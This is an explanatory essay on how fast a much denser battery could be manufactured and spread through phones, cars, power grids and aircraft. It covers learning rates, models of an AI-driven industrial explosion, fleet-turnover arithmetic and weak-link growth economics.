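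Changing one manufacturing step can take years. Most factories mix electrode material with a liquid and then dry it in long ovens. In 2019 Tesla bought Maxwell, which had developed a way to coat electrodes without the liquid. Tesla didn't announce until January 2026 that it was making both electrodes of its cells this way. The chemistry was familiar and Tesla had plenty of money, so a solid-state cell that needs several new steps could easily take longer.

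Low yield also makes cells more expensive. If the scrap is worthless, a cell that would cost $60 per kilowatt-hour with no waste costs $67 at a yield of 90% and $120 at 50%.

### Learning rates

Costs usually fall as manufacturers gain experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

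At a learning rate of 15%, each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 15%. Halving the cost takes about 4.3 doublings (0.85^4.3 ≈ 0.5), so a company has to raise its cumulative output roughly 19-fold.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Increase in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 96-fold |
| 15% | 4.3 | 19-fold |
| 20% | 3.1 | 9-fold |
| 25% | 2.4 | 5-fold |

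Estimates for other industries vary a lot. A table in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) puts the number of doublings needed to halve the cost at 2–10 for energy technologies and 1–2.5 for hardware. Production and research usually grow together, so it is hard to know how much of the fall in cost comes from experience. A company therefore can't assume that making more cells will by itself cut costs.

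A newcomer's success depends heavily on the cost of its first cells. The next table is for a newcomer that has already made one gigawatt-hour of cells, has a learning rate of 15%, and has to match ordinary cells' assumed price of $60 per kilowatt-hour from the start.

| Newcomer's starting cost ($/kWh) | Cumulative output before it breaks even (GWh) | Total loss until then |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | About $50 million |
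| 120 | 19 | About $260 million |
| 240 | 370 | About $6.6 billion |

Doubling the starting cost from $120 to $240 makes the loss about 25 times as large. An investor who can afford a factory could probably bear the loss in the middle row, but few could bear the loss in the last row. These figures exclude the cost of the factory itself.

The established manufacturers also keep learning. Each time they double their cumulative output, a newcomer with the same learning rate must double its output once more to catch up, so the total it needs rises from 19 gigawatt-hours to 38. But the newcomer can double much faster, going from one gigawatt-hour to two in a few months, while the lithium-ion industry has to produce several more terawatt-hours to double its total.

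A drone maker may be willing to pay $240 for higher energy density, but carmakers are less willing to, as the USABC's cost goals show. AI could help the newcomer most by lowering the starting cost, for example by finding the causes of scrap on the pilot line.

### What AI could do before the robots arrive

Forethought, a research group, expects automation to transform industry in three stages. It calls its paper a rough research note and is not very confident in the numbers.

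| Stage | What changes | Forethought's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI guides workers and manages companies | A one-off rise in physical output of about ten times |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots do the physical work, including making more robots | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Extremely small machines build other structures | Doubling in days or weeks |

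The tenfold rise in the first stage comes from multiplying three guesses: that workers become twice as productive, that organisations become three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers doubles as office workers change jobs. This looks too optimistic for a cell factory, where machines already do almost all the production. EFESO's plant needs only about 500 employees to make 1,900 cells an hour, and giving those employees better instructions wouldn't speed up the ovens that dry the electrodes.

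AI instructions would be more useful during construction and ramp-up, when companies are short of experienced people. Fraunhofer expects Europe's battery factories to lack about 100,000 skilled workers by 2030. An AI system trained on data from many factories could help a new technician diagnose a fault that would otherwise need a specialist from China or Korea. Automatic controls that measure a product and adjust the machines have already shortened start-up times in similar industries.

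However, AI needs data from the factory, and a new factory has hardly any. Fraunhofer calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because engineers need data to improve production but have to start production to get it. CATL could train an AI system on data from its other factories, but a start-up with a new process couldn't, so AI might initially help established manufacturers more than their challengers.

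### How fast could robots build an economy?

In the second stage, the workforce itself becomes something a factory can make. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to reproduce themselves would dramatically raise economic growth, even without automated research. Binder calculates how fast the physical economy could grow, using a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s:

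1. For every industry, record what it buys from every other industry. An aluminium smelter, for instance, buys ore and electricity.
2. Record the buildings and machines that each industry needs, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Replace the workers with robots and computer chips, and add everything needed to make these.
4. Assume that the economy reinvests all its output, then find the mix of industries that lets every one of them grow together at the fastest possible rate.

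The figures for the first two steps come from US government tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. The tables record what American companies bought, so the estimate of how much steel a factory needs is based on actual purchases.

A single factory shows roughly how the arithmetic works. If its machines are worth $1 million, and each year it makes $700,000 worth of new machines while $100,000 worth wear out, its stock of machines grows by 60% a year. With continuous growth:

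doubling time = 0.69 / growth rate = 0.69 / 0.6 = about 14 months

Binder's longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the complications one at a time. These are the doubling times in years, calculated from its growth rates:

| What the calculation includes | Machines run as much as today | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 |
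| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus people consuming almost half the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Output doubles in about a year under favourable assumptions, and in well under two years with construction delays. With today's running hours and a fairly normal level of consumption, doubling takes three years, which would still be about ten times as fast as today, when output takes decades to double.

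### The first doubling takes longer

The table describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries for the fastest growth. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine builders. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but would make up about 17% in the fastest-growing economy.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from today's economy and finds the fastest route to the new one that doesn't lower living standards. It uses energy production to represent the whole economy, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. With realistic construction delays and saving rates, energy production first doubles in about four to five years. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

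Binder expects the first years to feel like an investment boom. Investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. A start-up equipping a battery factory would compete with robot makers for the same machine tools. But robots need batteries, so the start-up would also have plenty of customers.

Materials and labour would probably stop limiting battery production well before the whole economy had doubled. At EFESO's price of €60 million per gigawatt-hour, enough factories to meet the world's 2023 battery demand would cost about €60 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. In Binder's model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries start out small.

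### Energy payback time

Energy limits how fast an automated economy can grow. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy that went into making it. If all of its output goes into making more panels, then:

highest possible growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

Today's large solar installations need roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. An economy that ran only on them would take at least eight months to double, even if energy were the only limit on its growth.

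The rest of the system slows growth further. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would take about 18 months to double, compared with ten or eleven months for one that kept using fossil fuels at today's costs. Neither figure includes construction delays. A reader commented on the series that four hours of storage wouldn't get a factory through the night, and Binder agreed. The faster growth from fossil fuels would cause severe climate damage, and oil would become scarce once the economy had grown about fourfold.

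Better engineering could lower this limit a lot. Panels built to last 25 years contain material for durability that is mostly unnecessary in an economy doubling every year, since most of its panels are new. Thin panels designed to last about a year could in principle generate as much energy as it took to make them within days or weeks. They would probably need new solar materials that few companies can yet make in bulk.

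The physics of ordinary machines doesn't support the argument beyond this point. Forethought's third stage relies instead on comparisons with animals to show that complicated things can reproduce quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But nobody knows how to build a machine that does the same, so a forecast for batteries shouldn't depend on it.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

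The robots' ability to do tasks reliably, such as threading electrode foil through a coating machine, matters much more than their price. Binder argues that the hardware is nearly good enough, because people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that AGI would supply the missing control. A $30,000 robot that replaced workers earning $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the doubling time with factories running around the clock rises only from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

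Chips could be another bottleneck. A reader of the series argued that it might be very hard to expand production of the most advanced chips every year, however much money companies spent. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the machinery to be a likely bottleneck, but hadn't investigated this in detail. The reader's objection seems reasonable, because a table with about 400 industries can't show whether one essential machine comes from a single supplier.

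Sustaining this growth would also require people to keep reinvesting. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months. There would be enough demand for the first few doublings, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. After that, growth would depend more on competition between companies and countries, including arms races.

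Permit delays slow growth less than one might expect. A four-year building project ties up money for about two years on average, because the company spends it gradually. If every building in Binder's model took four years, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 17. Companies can partly make up for slow projects by starting more of them, but any particular battery factory would still take the full four years.

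The estimate is probably too slow because it assumes 2017 production methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops that assumption and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. Robots don't need offices or canteens, and they could use older methods that take more labour and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. The faster estimate assumes that there are no regulatory delays and that every kind of building goes up as fast as the quickest on record. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years.

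Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. In a simple version of the model:

growth rate = (output per year / value of machines) × e^(−growth rate × delay)

If machines produce their own value in new machines every year and there is no construction delay, their number doubles in about eight months. A one-year delay raises the doubling time to 15 months. Making the machines twice as productive would cut it to ten months with the delay, or four months without it. AI can shorten many delays, but concrete still needs time to harden and furnace linings need time to cure.

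The tables also describe products that companies already know how to make. They can show how quickly robots could build a hundred more lithium-ion factories, but not how long engineers would need to reach a good yield with a ceramic electrolyte that nobody has mass-produced.

### Possible, but how likely?

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible, but objects that it shows "very little about its likelihood". The objection is fair, because Binder assumes AGI and then calculates how fast factories could multiply. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a similar view in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They take seriously the possibility of 30% annual growth in the world economy, but think high confidence is unwarranted because the prediction uses economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone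 has tested them.

Binder had already answered some of these doubts in August 2026, a few weeks before Grilo's post. Binder expects governments to slow the build-out through regulation but doubts they could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state could welcome them and collect the profits. Countries would have the same incentive, and would also have military power at stake. This competition is a good reason to expect that someone would build an automated economy, but a weaker reason to expect one within a few years, because most of today's factories, power lines and customers are in countries that regulate them heavily.

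Binder also argues that slow diffusion would delay the explosion without preventing it. Binder calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. AGI workers might also spread faster than most technologies, since a company could take them on much as it hires skilled staff. But those few years could be a large part of the wait between AGI's arrival and a better battery in ordinary cars.

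The same difference affects Binder's answer about tasks that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That works for a task that more people can finish sooner or do more often, but extra workers don't shorten a battery's life test.

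## How quickly would a better battery change cars, power grids and aircraft?

Suppose the new battery's first cells cost $240 per kilowatt-hour, while ordinary cells cost $60. How much this difference matters depends on how big a battery the buyer needs.

| Use | What matters most | Energy in one battery | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Energy per litre | 15 Wh | $2.70 |
| Small drone | Energy per kilogram | 100 Wh | $18 |
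| Car | Cost, then charging time | 60 kWh | $10,800 |
| 90-seat electric aircraft | Energy per kilogram | 12,600 kWh | $2.3 million |
| Large grid battery | Cost over its whole life | 300,000 kWh | $54 million |

The new battery would probably start in small devices, as Sony's lithium-ion battery did, and reach cars and grids once it was cheaper, because a higher battery price would hardly matter to a phone maker. Aircraft makers could afford it early but would need years to design and certify aircraft that use it.

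### Phones and drones could change within two years

Phone makers release new models every year and need little battery capacity. The roughly 1.2 billion phones sold in a year use 18 gigawatt-hours of cells, at 15 watt-hours each, which is about a third of the annual output of one modern battery factory. If people keep a phone for four years, they replace half of all phones in two years. If the new battery's share of sales rose evenly from zero to 100% over those two years, a quarter of the phones in use would have it by the end.

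In a recent precedent, the Chinese company Honor began selling a phone with a silicon–carbon anode in 2023, and within about two years several rivals were using the same type of anode to sell phones with noticeably higher-capacity batteries. A lithium-metal anode would be harder to fit in a phone because it thickens every time it charges, and phones have little room for that. Laptops are limited by airline rules, which generally let passengers carry batteries of up to 100 watt-hours without special permission. Some large laptops are already just under that limit, so a denser battery would make them lighter but wouldn't let them run longer.

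Drones would gain the most. With a battery of the same weight, flight time rises roughly in line with energy density, so doubling the density would let a drone that flies for 30 minutes fly for about an hour. Many owners could buy new packs for their current drones. Delivery companies would gain less at first, because many countries require pilots to keep their drones in sight unless the regulator has approved longer-distance flights.

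### What a denser battery does for a car

Doubling the energy density of battery cells would help a carmaker only modestly. Today's best cells for a 60-kilowatt-hour battery weigh about 220 kilograms, so the new cells would save 110 kilograms in a car that might weigh 1,800. The carmaker could instead keep the weight the same and double the range, but would have to pay for another 60 kilowatt-hours of cells, or about $6,000 at 2026 prices.

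Cheaper batteries have done more to increase sales. In China, electric cars had reached the same price as petrol cars in almost every segment by 2025, according to McKerracher. Kothari reports that the average pack cost $88 per kilowatt-hour in China in 2026, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America. For a 60-kilowatt-hour battery, the gap between China and North America is about $3,400. A denser cell at the same price per kilowatt-hour wouldn't close that gap.

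### Replacing the cars on the road

Even a battery that every carmaker wanted would take many years to reach most cars. If cars last 15 years and sales are steady, owners replace one fifteenth of the fleet, or 6.7%, each year. Suppose the new battery's share of sales rises evenly from zero to all new cars over ten years. Its average share in that time is half, so:

share of the fleet after ten years = 10 × 6.7% × ½ = 33%

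The battery would take just under eight years to be in 20% of the fleet, the threshold for widespread commercialisation. The next table shows what would speed this up.

| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years to reach all sales | 8% | 33% | 67% | 92% |
| Five years to reach all sales | 17% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| All sales from the first day | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
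| Ten years to reach all sales, with owners scrapping cars after ten years | 13% | 50% | 88% | 100% |

Adoption usually follows an S-curve, so the real figures would probably start lower. The third row is impossible in practice, because about 80 million new cars a year would need 4,800 gigawatt-hours of cells, the output of nearly a hundred large factories. But even if every new car had the new battery from launch, a third of drivers would still have older cars ten years later.

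Early scrapping raises the ten-year figure from 33% to 50%, but the car industry would have to sell 50% more cars than usual, and somebody would have to pay owners to give up cars that still work. Robots could change this if they made cars much cheaper, and so could self-driving taxis. A taxi that covered 100,000 kilometres a year would reach 450,000 kilometres in four and a half years, so its owner would replace it about three times as often as a private car.

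Refitting old cars would help less. If garages put the new battery into a tenth of the fleet, the ten-year share would rise from 33% to 43%. But only electric cars can use the battery, and they made up about 5% of the world's cars in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. Packs also differ in shape, voltage and software, so a garage would need an approved replacement for each model. A driver whose battery still works has little reason to spend $6,000 or more on a new one.

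### What is happening in Norway and China

Norway fits the fleet arithmetic fairly well. The IEA found that about 97% of new cars there were electric in 2025, but only a little over a third of the cars on the road were. *Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos* (2026) reports that the share of new cars reached 97.7% in November 2026. It was about 3% in 2012. The government raised the share mainly by taxing petrol cars heavily and exempting electric ones, and it is now phasing out the exemption.

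China is at an earlier stage, with electric cars making up almost 55% of sales and 13% of the fleet in 2025. Its government paid people about $2,750 to replace an old car with a new electric one, compared with $2,050 for a new petrol car. Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026) reports that electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up 64.3% of sales by October 2026.

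Sales shares can mislead about speed, though. Global Times' *China's NEV retail sales pass 1 million in October* (2026) puts the electric share of cars sold to Chinese buyers at a record 67.5%, up 10.5 percentage points in a year, even though the number of electric cars sold fell by 13.7%. These figures imply that the whole market shrank by about 27%, and sales of other cars by about 45%. If sales stayed that low, China would replace its fleet more slowly even as the electric share of sales kept setting records.

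Governments can speed up or slow electric car sales, sometimes within months. In Türkiye, electric cars went from just over 1% of sales in 2022 to more than 20% in 2025, helped by a registration tax of 10%, compared with 45–80% for petrol cars. The United States ended its tax credits in September 2025, and sales in the next quarter were 45% lower than a year earlier. Fuel prices also affect sales. The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) links a surge in Europe, Australia and Korea in the second quarter of 2026 to the energy crisis caused by war in the Middle East. These changes happened with existing batteries, so a better battery isn't the only way to speed up adoption and wouldn't guarantee it.

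### Chargers and electricians

Fast charging needs a powerful charger as well as a cell that can handle the power. Charging a 60-kilowatt-hour battery from 10% to 80% in ten minutes takes about 250 kilowatts. A battery twice as large would need 500 kilowatts for the same charge time. A station with ten of these larger chargers would need 5 megawatts, which often requires a new grid connection. Electricians have to install this equipment, and mechanics need training before they can safely open a high-voltage pack.

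The number of chargers may not keep up with the number of electric cars. Charger installations in China were falling year on year in autumn 2026, according to Gasgoo's *In October, 6 of 10 Cars Sold Were NEVs* (2026). In Japan, electric cars made up less than 3% of sales in 2025. The IEA attributes this to carmakers' focus on hybrids, a shortage of chargers and the large number of people who live in flats without their own parking space.

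A longer range would solve some of this. Someone who drives 12,000 kilometres a year has to charge a car with a 600-kilometre range about every 18 days, and one with a 1,200-kilometre range about every 36. A driver without a charger at home could manage the longer interval quite easily. Today's electric cars suit these drivers least, so a denser battery might help them more than anyone else, if they could afford the bigger pack.

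### Power grids need a cheap battery

Grid operators can ignore weight and choose batteries for their cost and durability. About 90% of the battery storage installed in 2025 used lithium iron phosphate, up from well under half five years earlier, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. These cells are cheap and withstand frequent charging better than nickel-based ones.

Dividing the price of the battery by the number of times it can be used shows why this matters:

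battery cost per kilowatt-hour delivered = price per kilowatt-hour of capacity / cycle life

A denser battery with a much shorter life would be a bad purchase for a grid operator, even at the same price. A pack that costs $89 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 6,000 cycles adds about 1.5 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour it delivers. If it lasted only 750 cycles, the USABC's goal for a high-energy car cell, it would add almost 12 cents.

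Grid storage is already growing quickly without it. Companies added 108 gigawatts in 2025, 40% more than the year before, and more than the gas industry has ever added in one year, according to the IEA's *Battery storage is scaling up and taking on a larger system role* (2026). Forecasters have struggled to keep up. BNEF expected 92 gigawatts in 2025 and later counted 112, as Colthorpe (2026) reports in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*. It now expects 188 in 2026. (That would be 68% more than 112, so the 45% in the title must start from a different figure.)

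California went from less than one gigawatt of batteries in 2019 to more than 17 in 2026. On the evening of 29 March, they briefly supplied over 40% of the state's electricity. So a cheap battery can change a power system in about seven years, at least where there is plenty of solar power to store. Public support also helps. In Australia, where state and federal governments offered incentives, homes and businesses installed about 3.4 gigawatts of batteries in 2025, up from 0.2 the year before.

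Building a large grid battery typically takes 275 days, but in Europe, the United States and Japan the whole project takes two to two and a half years. The IEA attributes much of the difference to permits, finance and waiting for a grid connection. A new cell wouldn't shorten any of these, except on a site that already has a connection. There, the owner could replace a two-hour battery with a four-hour one that delivers the same power, and denser cells would help it fit.

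### How good does an aircraft battery have to be?

Aircraft are where energy per kilogram matters most. To a first approximation, the range of an electric aircraft is:

range = (energy per kilogram of battery × battery's share of total weight × efficiency × lift/drag) / g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and lift/drag is higher when the air slows the aircraft less. If a battery pack stores 360 watt-hours (1.3 million joules) per kilogram and makes up 46% of the aircraft's weight, an efficiency of 80% and lift 20 times the drag give a range of about 970 kilometres. This assumes the pilot could use all the charge.

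The first two of these numbers come from *Battery Performance Metrics for Large Electric Passenger Aircraft*, by de Vries, Wolleswinkel and colleagues (2024). Several of the researchers work for Elysian, a Dutch company developing a 90-seat electric aircraft. The team calculates a range of 800 kilometres after allowing for charge that the pilot can't use. The aircraft carries a small gas turbine and some fuel for emergencies, such as a diversion to another airport.

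Other estimates of an aircraft's battery requirements are much higher. The Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), which supports British aerospace research, gives one set in *Aerospace Battery Requirements* (2026). The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, gives another in *CO2 emissions from commercial aviation*, and the engineer Venkat Viswanathan gives a third in *Batteries for Electric Aircraft*.

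| Estimate (Wh/kg) | Regional aircraft | Single-aisle airliner | Wide-body airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues | 240 for 500 km, 360 for 800 km, 440 for 1,000 km | – | – |
| ATI | Over 400 with a turbine to extend the range, over 1,000 fully electric | Over 1,500 | – |
| Viswanathan | 600 | 820 | 1,280 |
| ICCT | 1,500 | 2,300 | 5,100 |

Much of the disagreement is about the flight each aircraft has to make. The ICCT's regional aircraft flies 1,500 kilometres with 104 passengers, well beyond what Elysian is attempting. It also matters whether engineers adapt an existing aircraft or design a new one. An airliner burns fuel as it flies and lands much lighter than it took off, but a battery weighs the same at the end of the flight. *Enumerating the technological viability and climate impact of jet electrification* (2025) modelled 47 existing aircraft with batteries of 300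 watt-hours per kilogram. On a flight of 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), all of them would exceed their maximum landing weight. They would need batteries of 1,400 watt-hours per kilogram on average. Elysian avoids this problem by designing the whole aircraft around 35 tonnes of batteries in the wings.

These figures are mostly for complete packs, which weigh more than their cells. De Vries and colleagues assume that a pack stores 80% as much energy per kilogram as its cells. On that assumption, doubling the energy per kilogram of today's best cells would give a pack of about 430 watt-hours per kilogram, and tripling it would give about 650. Doubling would be enough for short regional flights with a turbine in reserve. Even tripling would fall far short of the ATI's figure for a single-aisle airliner, or for a regional aircraft that flies on batteries alone.

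Short flights are common but have a relatively small effect on oil use and the climate. Routes of up to 1,000 kilometres account for about half of scheduled passenger flights but only 20% of aviation's carbon dioxide emissions.

An aircraft battery would also have to withstand frequent charging. The ATI assumes that a regional aircraft makes eight flights a day, or about 3,000 charges a year, so a battery with a cycle life of 1,000 might last four months, or longer if short flights used only part of the charge. At the 2026 price of car packs, replacing Elysian's 12,600-kilowatt-hour battery every 1,000 flights would cost only about $1,300 a flight, or $15 a seat. Aviation cells would cost more, since makers produce them in small numbers to stricter standards. Even so, an airline could afford a better battery long before most drivers could.

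Charging that battery from 10% to 95% in 45 minutes takes about 14 megawatts, so an airport charging ten aircraft at once would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces.

### Why airliners can't change quickly

De Vries and colleagues point out that engineers can't finish some of the design and certification of an electric aircraft until its battery is proven. Even if a better battery went on sale tomorrow, the slowest part of the process would still be ahead. The American regulator, the FAA, takes between five and nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, and typically three to five for a new version of an existing one. Boeing's 737 MAX, a new version, took five. Two of them crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, and regulators are unlikely to be less strict with the first airliner to carry 35 tonnes of batteries.

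The FAA wants to certify aircraft faster and plans to modernise the process for new commercial models, according to FLYING's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process*. AI could help by designing the aircraft and preparing the documents, but engineers would still have to set cells on fire to show that the pack contains the damage, and pilots would still have to fly the test aircraft.

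Airlines then have to buy the aircraft. If aircraft last 25 years and the electric model takes ten years to reach all sales of its type, it would make up 20% of the fleet by then. Including the time for certification, that is 15 to 19 years after the battery went on sale. Even the uses that the ATI calls short-term would probably not reach the market until the mid to late 2030s.

Small electric aircraft that take off vertically are closer to commercial use, because today's cells can meet their requirement, which the ATI puts at just over 200 watt-hours per kilogram. *Beta Technologies takes electric planes to new territories* (White, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA allowed the American company to fly prospective customers in one of these aircraft for market research, a step towards commercial flights. A better battery would let them fly further, but battery performance isn't what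 keeps them from carrying paying passengers.

### Who would lose?

The IEA estimates that electric cars displaced 1.2 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, a little over 1% of world demand. If displacement grows in proportion to the number of electric cars, replacing a third of the world's cars would displace about 8 million barrels a day. This would affect oil producers well before then. Between June 2014 and January 2015 the price of oil more than halved, partly because the world was producing one or two million barrels a day more than it used.

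The new battery would not cause all of that. The IEA already expects electric cars to reach around half of world sales by 2035, and sales of combustion cars don't return to their 2017 peak in any of its scenarios. A better battery would hurt oil producers only by replacing petrol cars that drivers would otherwise have bought. If it mostly went into cars that would have been electric anyway, it would mainly hurt other battery makers.

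Companies that make engines, gearboxes and exhausts have less room to adapt, because an electric car needs no engine or exhaust and only a simple gearbox. Foreign carmakers have the same problem in China. In October 2026, electric cars made up 84.8% of the cars sold there by Chinese brands, but only 19.7% of those sold by the main joint ventures with foreign companies, according to Global Times. Battery factories can often find other customers. When car sales disappointed, LG, SK On, General Motors and Tesla moved some of their American production to grid storage, Kothari notes. A lithium-ion factory could also switch to grid storage if carmakers wanted a new cell that its machines couldn't make.

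Investors can put money into a new battery long before it goes on sale. In December 2020 they briefly valued QuantumScape at more than Ford, although QuantumScape had no product to sell. Drivers also act on what they expect. Americans hurried to buy electric cars before the tax credits ended in 2025, which made the later drop in sales look worse. A credible announcement of a much better battery could instead make drivers wait, keeping their old petrol cars for another two years. That would hurt the makers of today's electric cars first and temporarily slow the move away from oil.

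Oil producers could respond in two ways, and it is hard to know which would have the larger effect. If they stopped investing in new fields too early, oil would become scarce and expensive, and drivers would switch to electric cars sooner, as many did in 2026. But a country with large reserves might sell as much as possible while it still could, which would make petrol cheaper just as the new battery was competing with it. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox.

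## Would the whole economy grow faster?

Even an excellent new battery would hardly change a country's growth rate. Economists usually measure growth by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. When a product becomes cheaper to make, the gain is roughly:

rise in GDP = product's share of GDP × fall in its cost

Suppose road transport, including vehicles, fuel and repairs, makes up 5% of the economy, and a better battery makes it a fifth cheaper. GDP would rise by about 1%. If the battery took 15 years to spread, it would raise annual growth by about 0.07 percentage points, for example from 2% to 2.07%. Reaching 3% would require about fifteen inventions of that size spreading at the same time.

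Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electric light, cars, antibiotics and computers didn't permanently raise that rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, who studied research budgets) points out that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on the desktop than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed inventions on this scale just to keep growing at 2%.

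AI could have a larger effect than a single product because it could do some of the tasks in every industry, including the research that leads to new products. How much faster the economy grows depends on how many tasks AI can do and how much the remaining tasks slow everything else down.

### Why weak links slow growth

A weak link is a task that is essential and slow to improve, and so limits the output of the whole process. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the economy around such tasks. Total output, Y, depends on the amount of each task, Yᵢ, and its importance, αᵢ:

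Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays limited even when the amount of one task is unlimited.

Take an economy with two equally important tasks, designing products and making them, each with an output of 1. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes the inner exponent −2.33 and the outer one −0.43. If AI makes design ten times as productive and nothing else changes:

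Y = (½ × 10^−2.33 + ½ × 1^−2.33)^−0.43 = 1.34

So ten times as much design raises total output by only 34%. The table shows how much this depends on σ.

| Output of design | Total output if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited |

In the σ = 0.3 column, almost all the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. The middle column uses the harmonic mean, which matched the typical research field in the study that Benjamin Jones cites. In the last column, design can make up for any shortage of manufacturing, so total output has no limit.

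The same reasoning gives the gain from making any part of the economy infinitely productive. If that part has a share s of GDP:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%, and even with σ at 0.5 the gain would be only 2%. Doing all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise it by 19%. (They print 18%, but their formula comes to 19%.)

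That calculation leaves out what the former office workers do next. If they all moved to the physical tasks that people still do, and did them as well as the people already doing them, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. Either gain would happen only once. Spread over ten years, the 19% gain would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the usual rate.

### Two simulations of the next fifty years

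To find out what happens as machines take over more tasks, Jones and Tonetti first measured how quickly this had happened in the past. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far each had been automated over the decades. For American private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti conclude that automation matters mainly because machines improve faster than people. Each time a machine takes over a task, performance on that task starts improving at the machine's rate. They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened. But these results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks were automated, and they call the measurement "heroic". If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated,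 machines in private business may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6.

In the simulations, automation also speeds up research, which improves the machines and leads to more automation. In one simulation in the March 2026 version, this process continues at its historical pace, and in another, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

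| | Past pattern continues | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | Just over 2% | Almost 10% |
| Later | 2.5% in 2075 | Infinite income by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

If the past pattern continues, incomes in 2060 would be only 13% higher than with steady 2% growth. For about 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97% of them.

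Incomes can't literally become infinite, because a shortage of energy, land or something else would eventually stop growth from accelerating. The equations give infinite incomes because they include no such limit.

Even the fast simulation takes about forty years to reach this point. Jones and Tonetti use a number, Φ, for how strongly growth feeds on itself. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and in a simplified version of the model the wait is:

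years until the explosion = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × starting growth rate)

With the computer industry's figures, Φ is 2.06 and starting growth is 4.2%, which puts an explosion in growth about 23 years away. In the full simulation it takes longer because of weak links. If the past pattern continues, Φ is 0.95, just too low for an explosion, although growth would still rise slowly towards 19% a year in the very distant future.

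Jones and Tonetti label their numbers preliminary, and the numbers have changed since the first version. When they presented the paper in February 2026, they expected any explosion to be delayed by about 75 years, according to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). In slides for a talk on 1 May, Jones (2026) raised the fast simulation's growth to 13%. Bayesian Investor, a critic who heard Jones speak, puts that growth rate in 2040 and reports that the elasticity is now 0.2 (*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, 2026).

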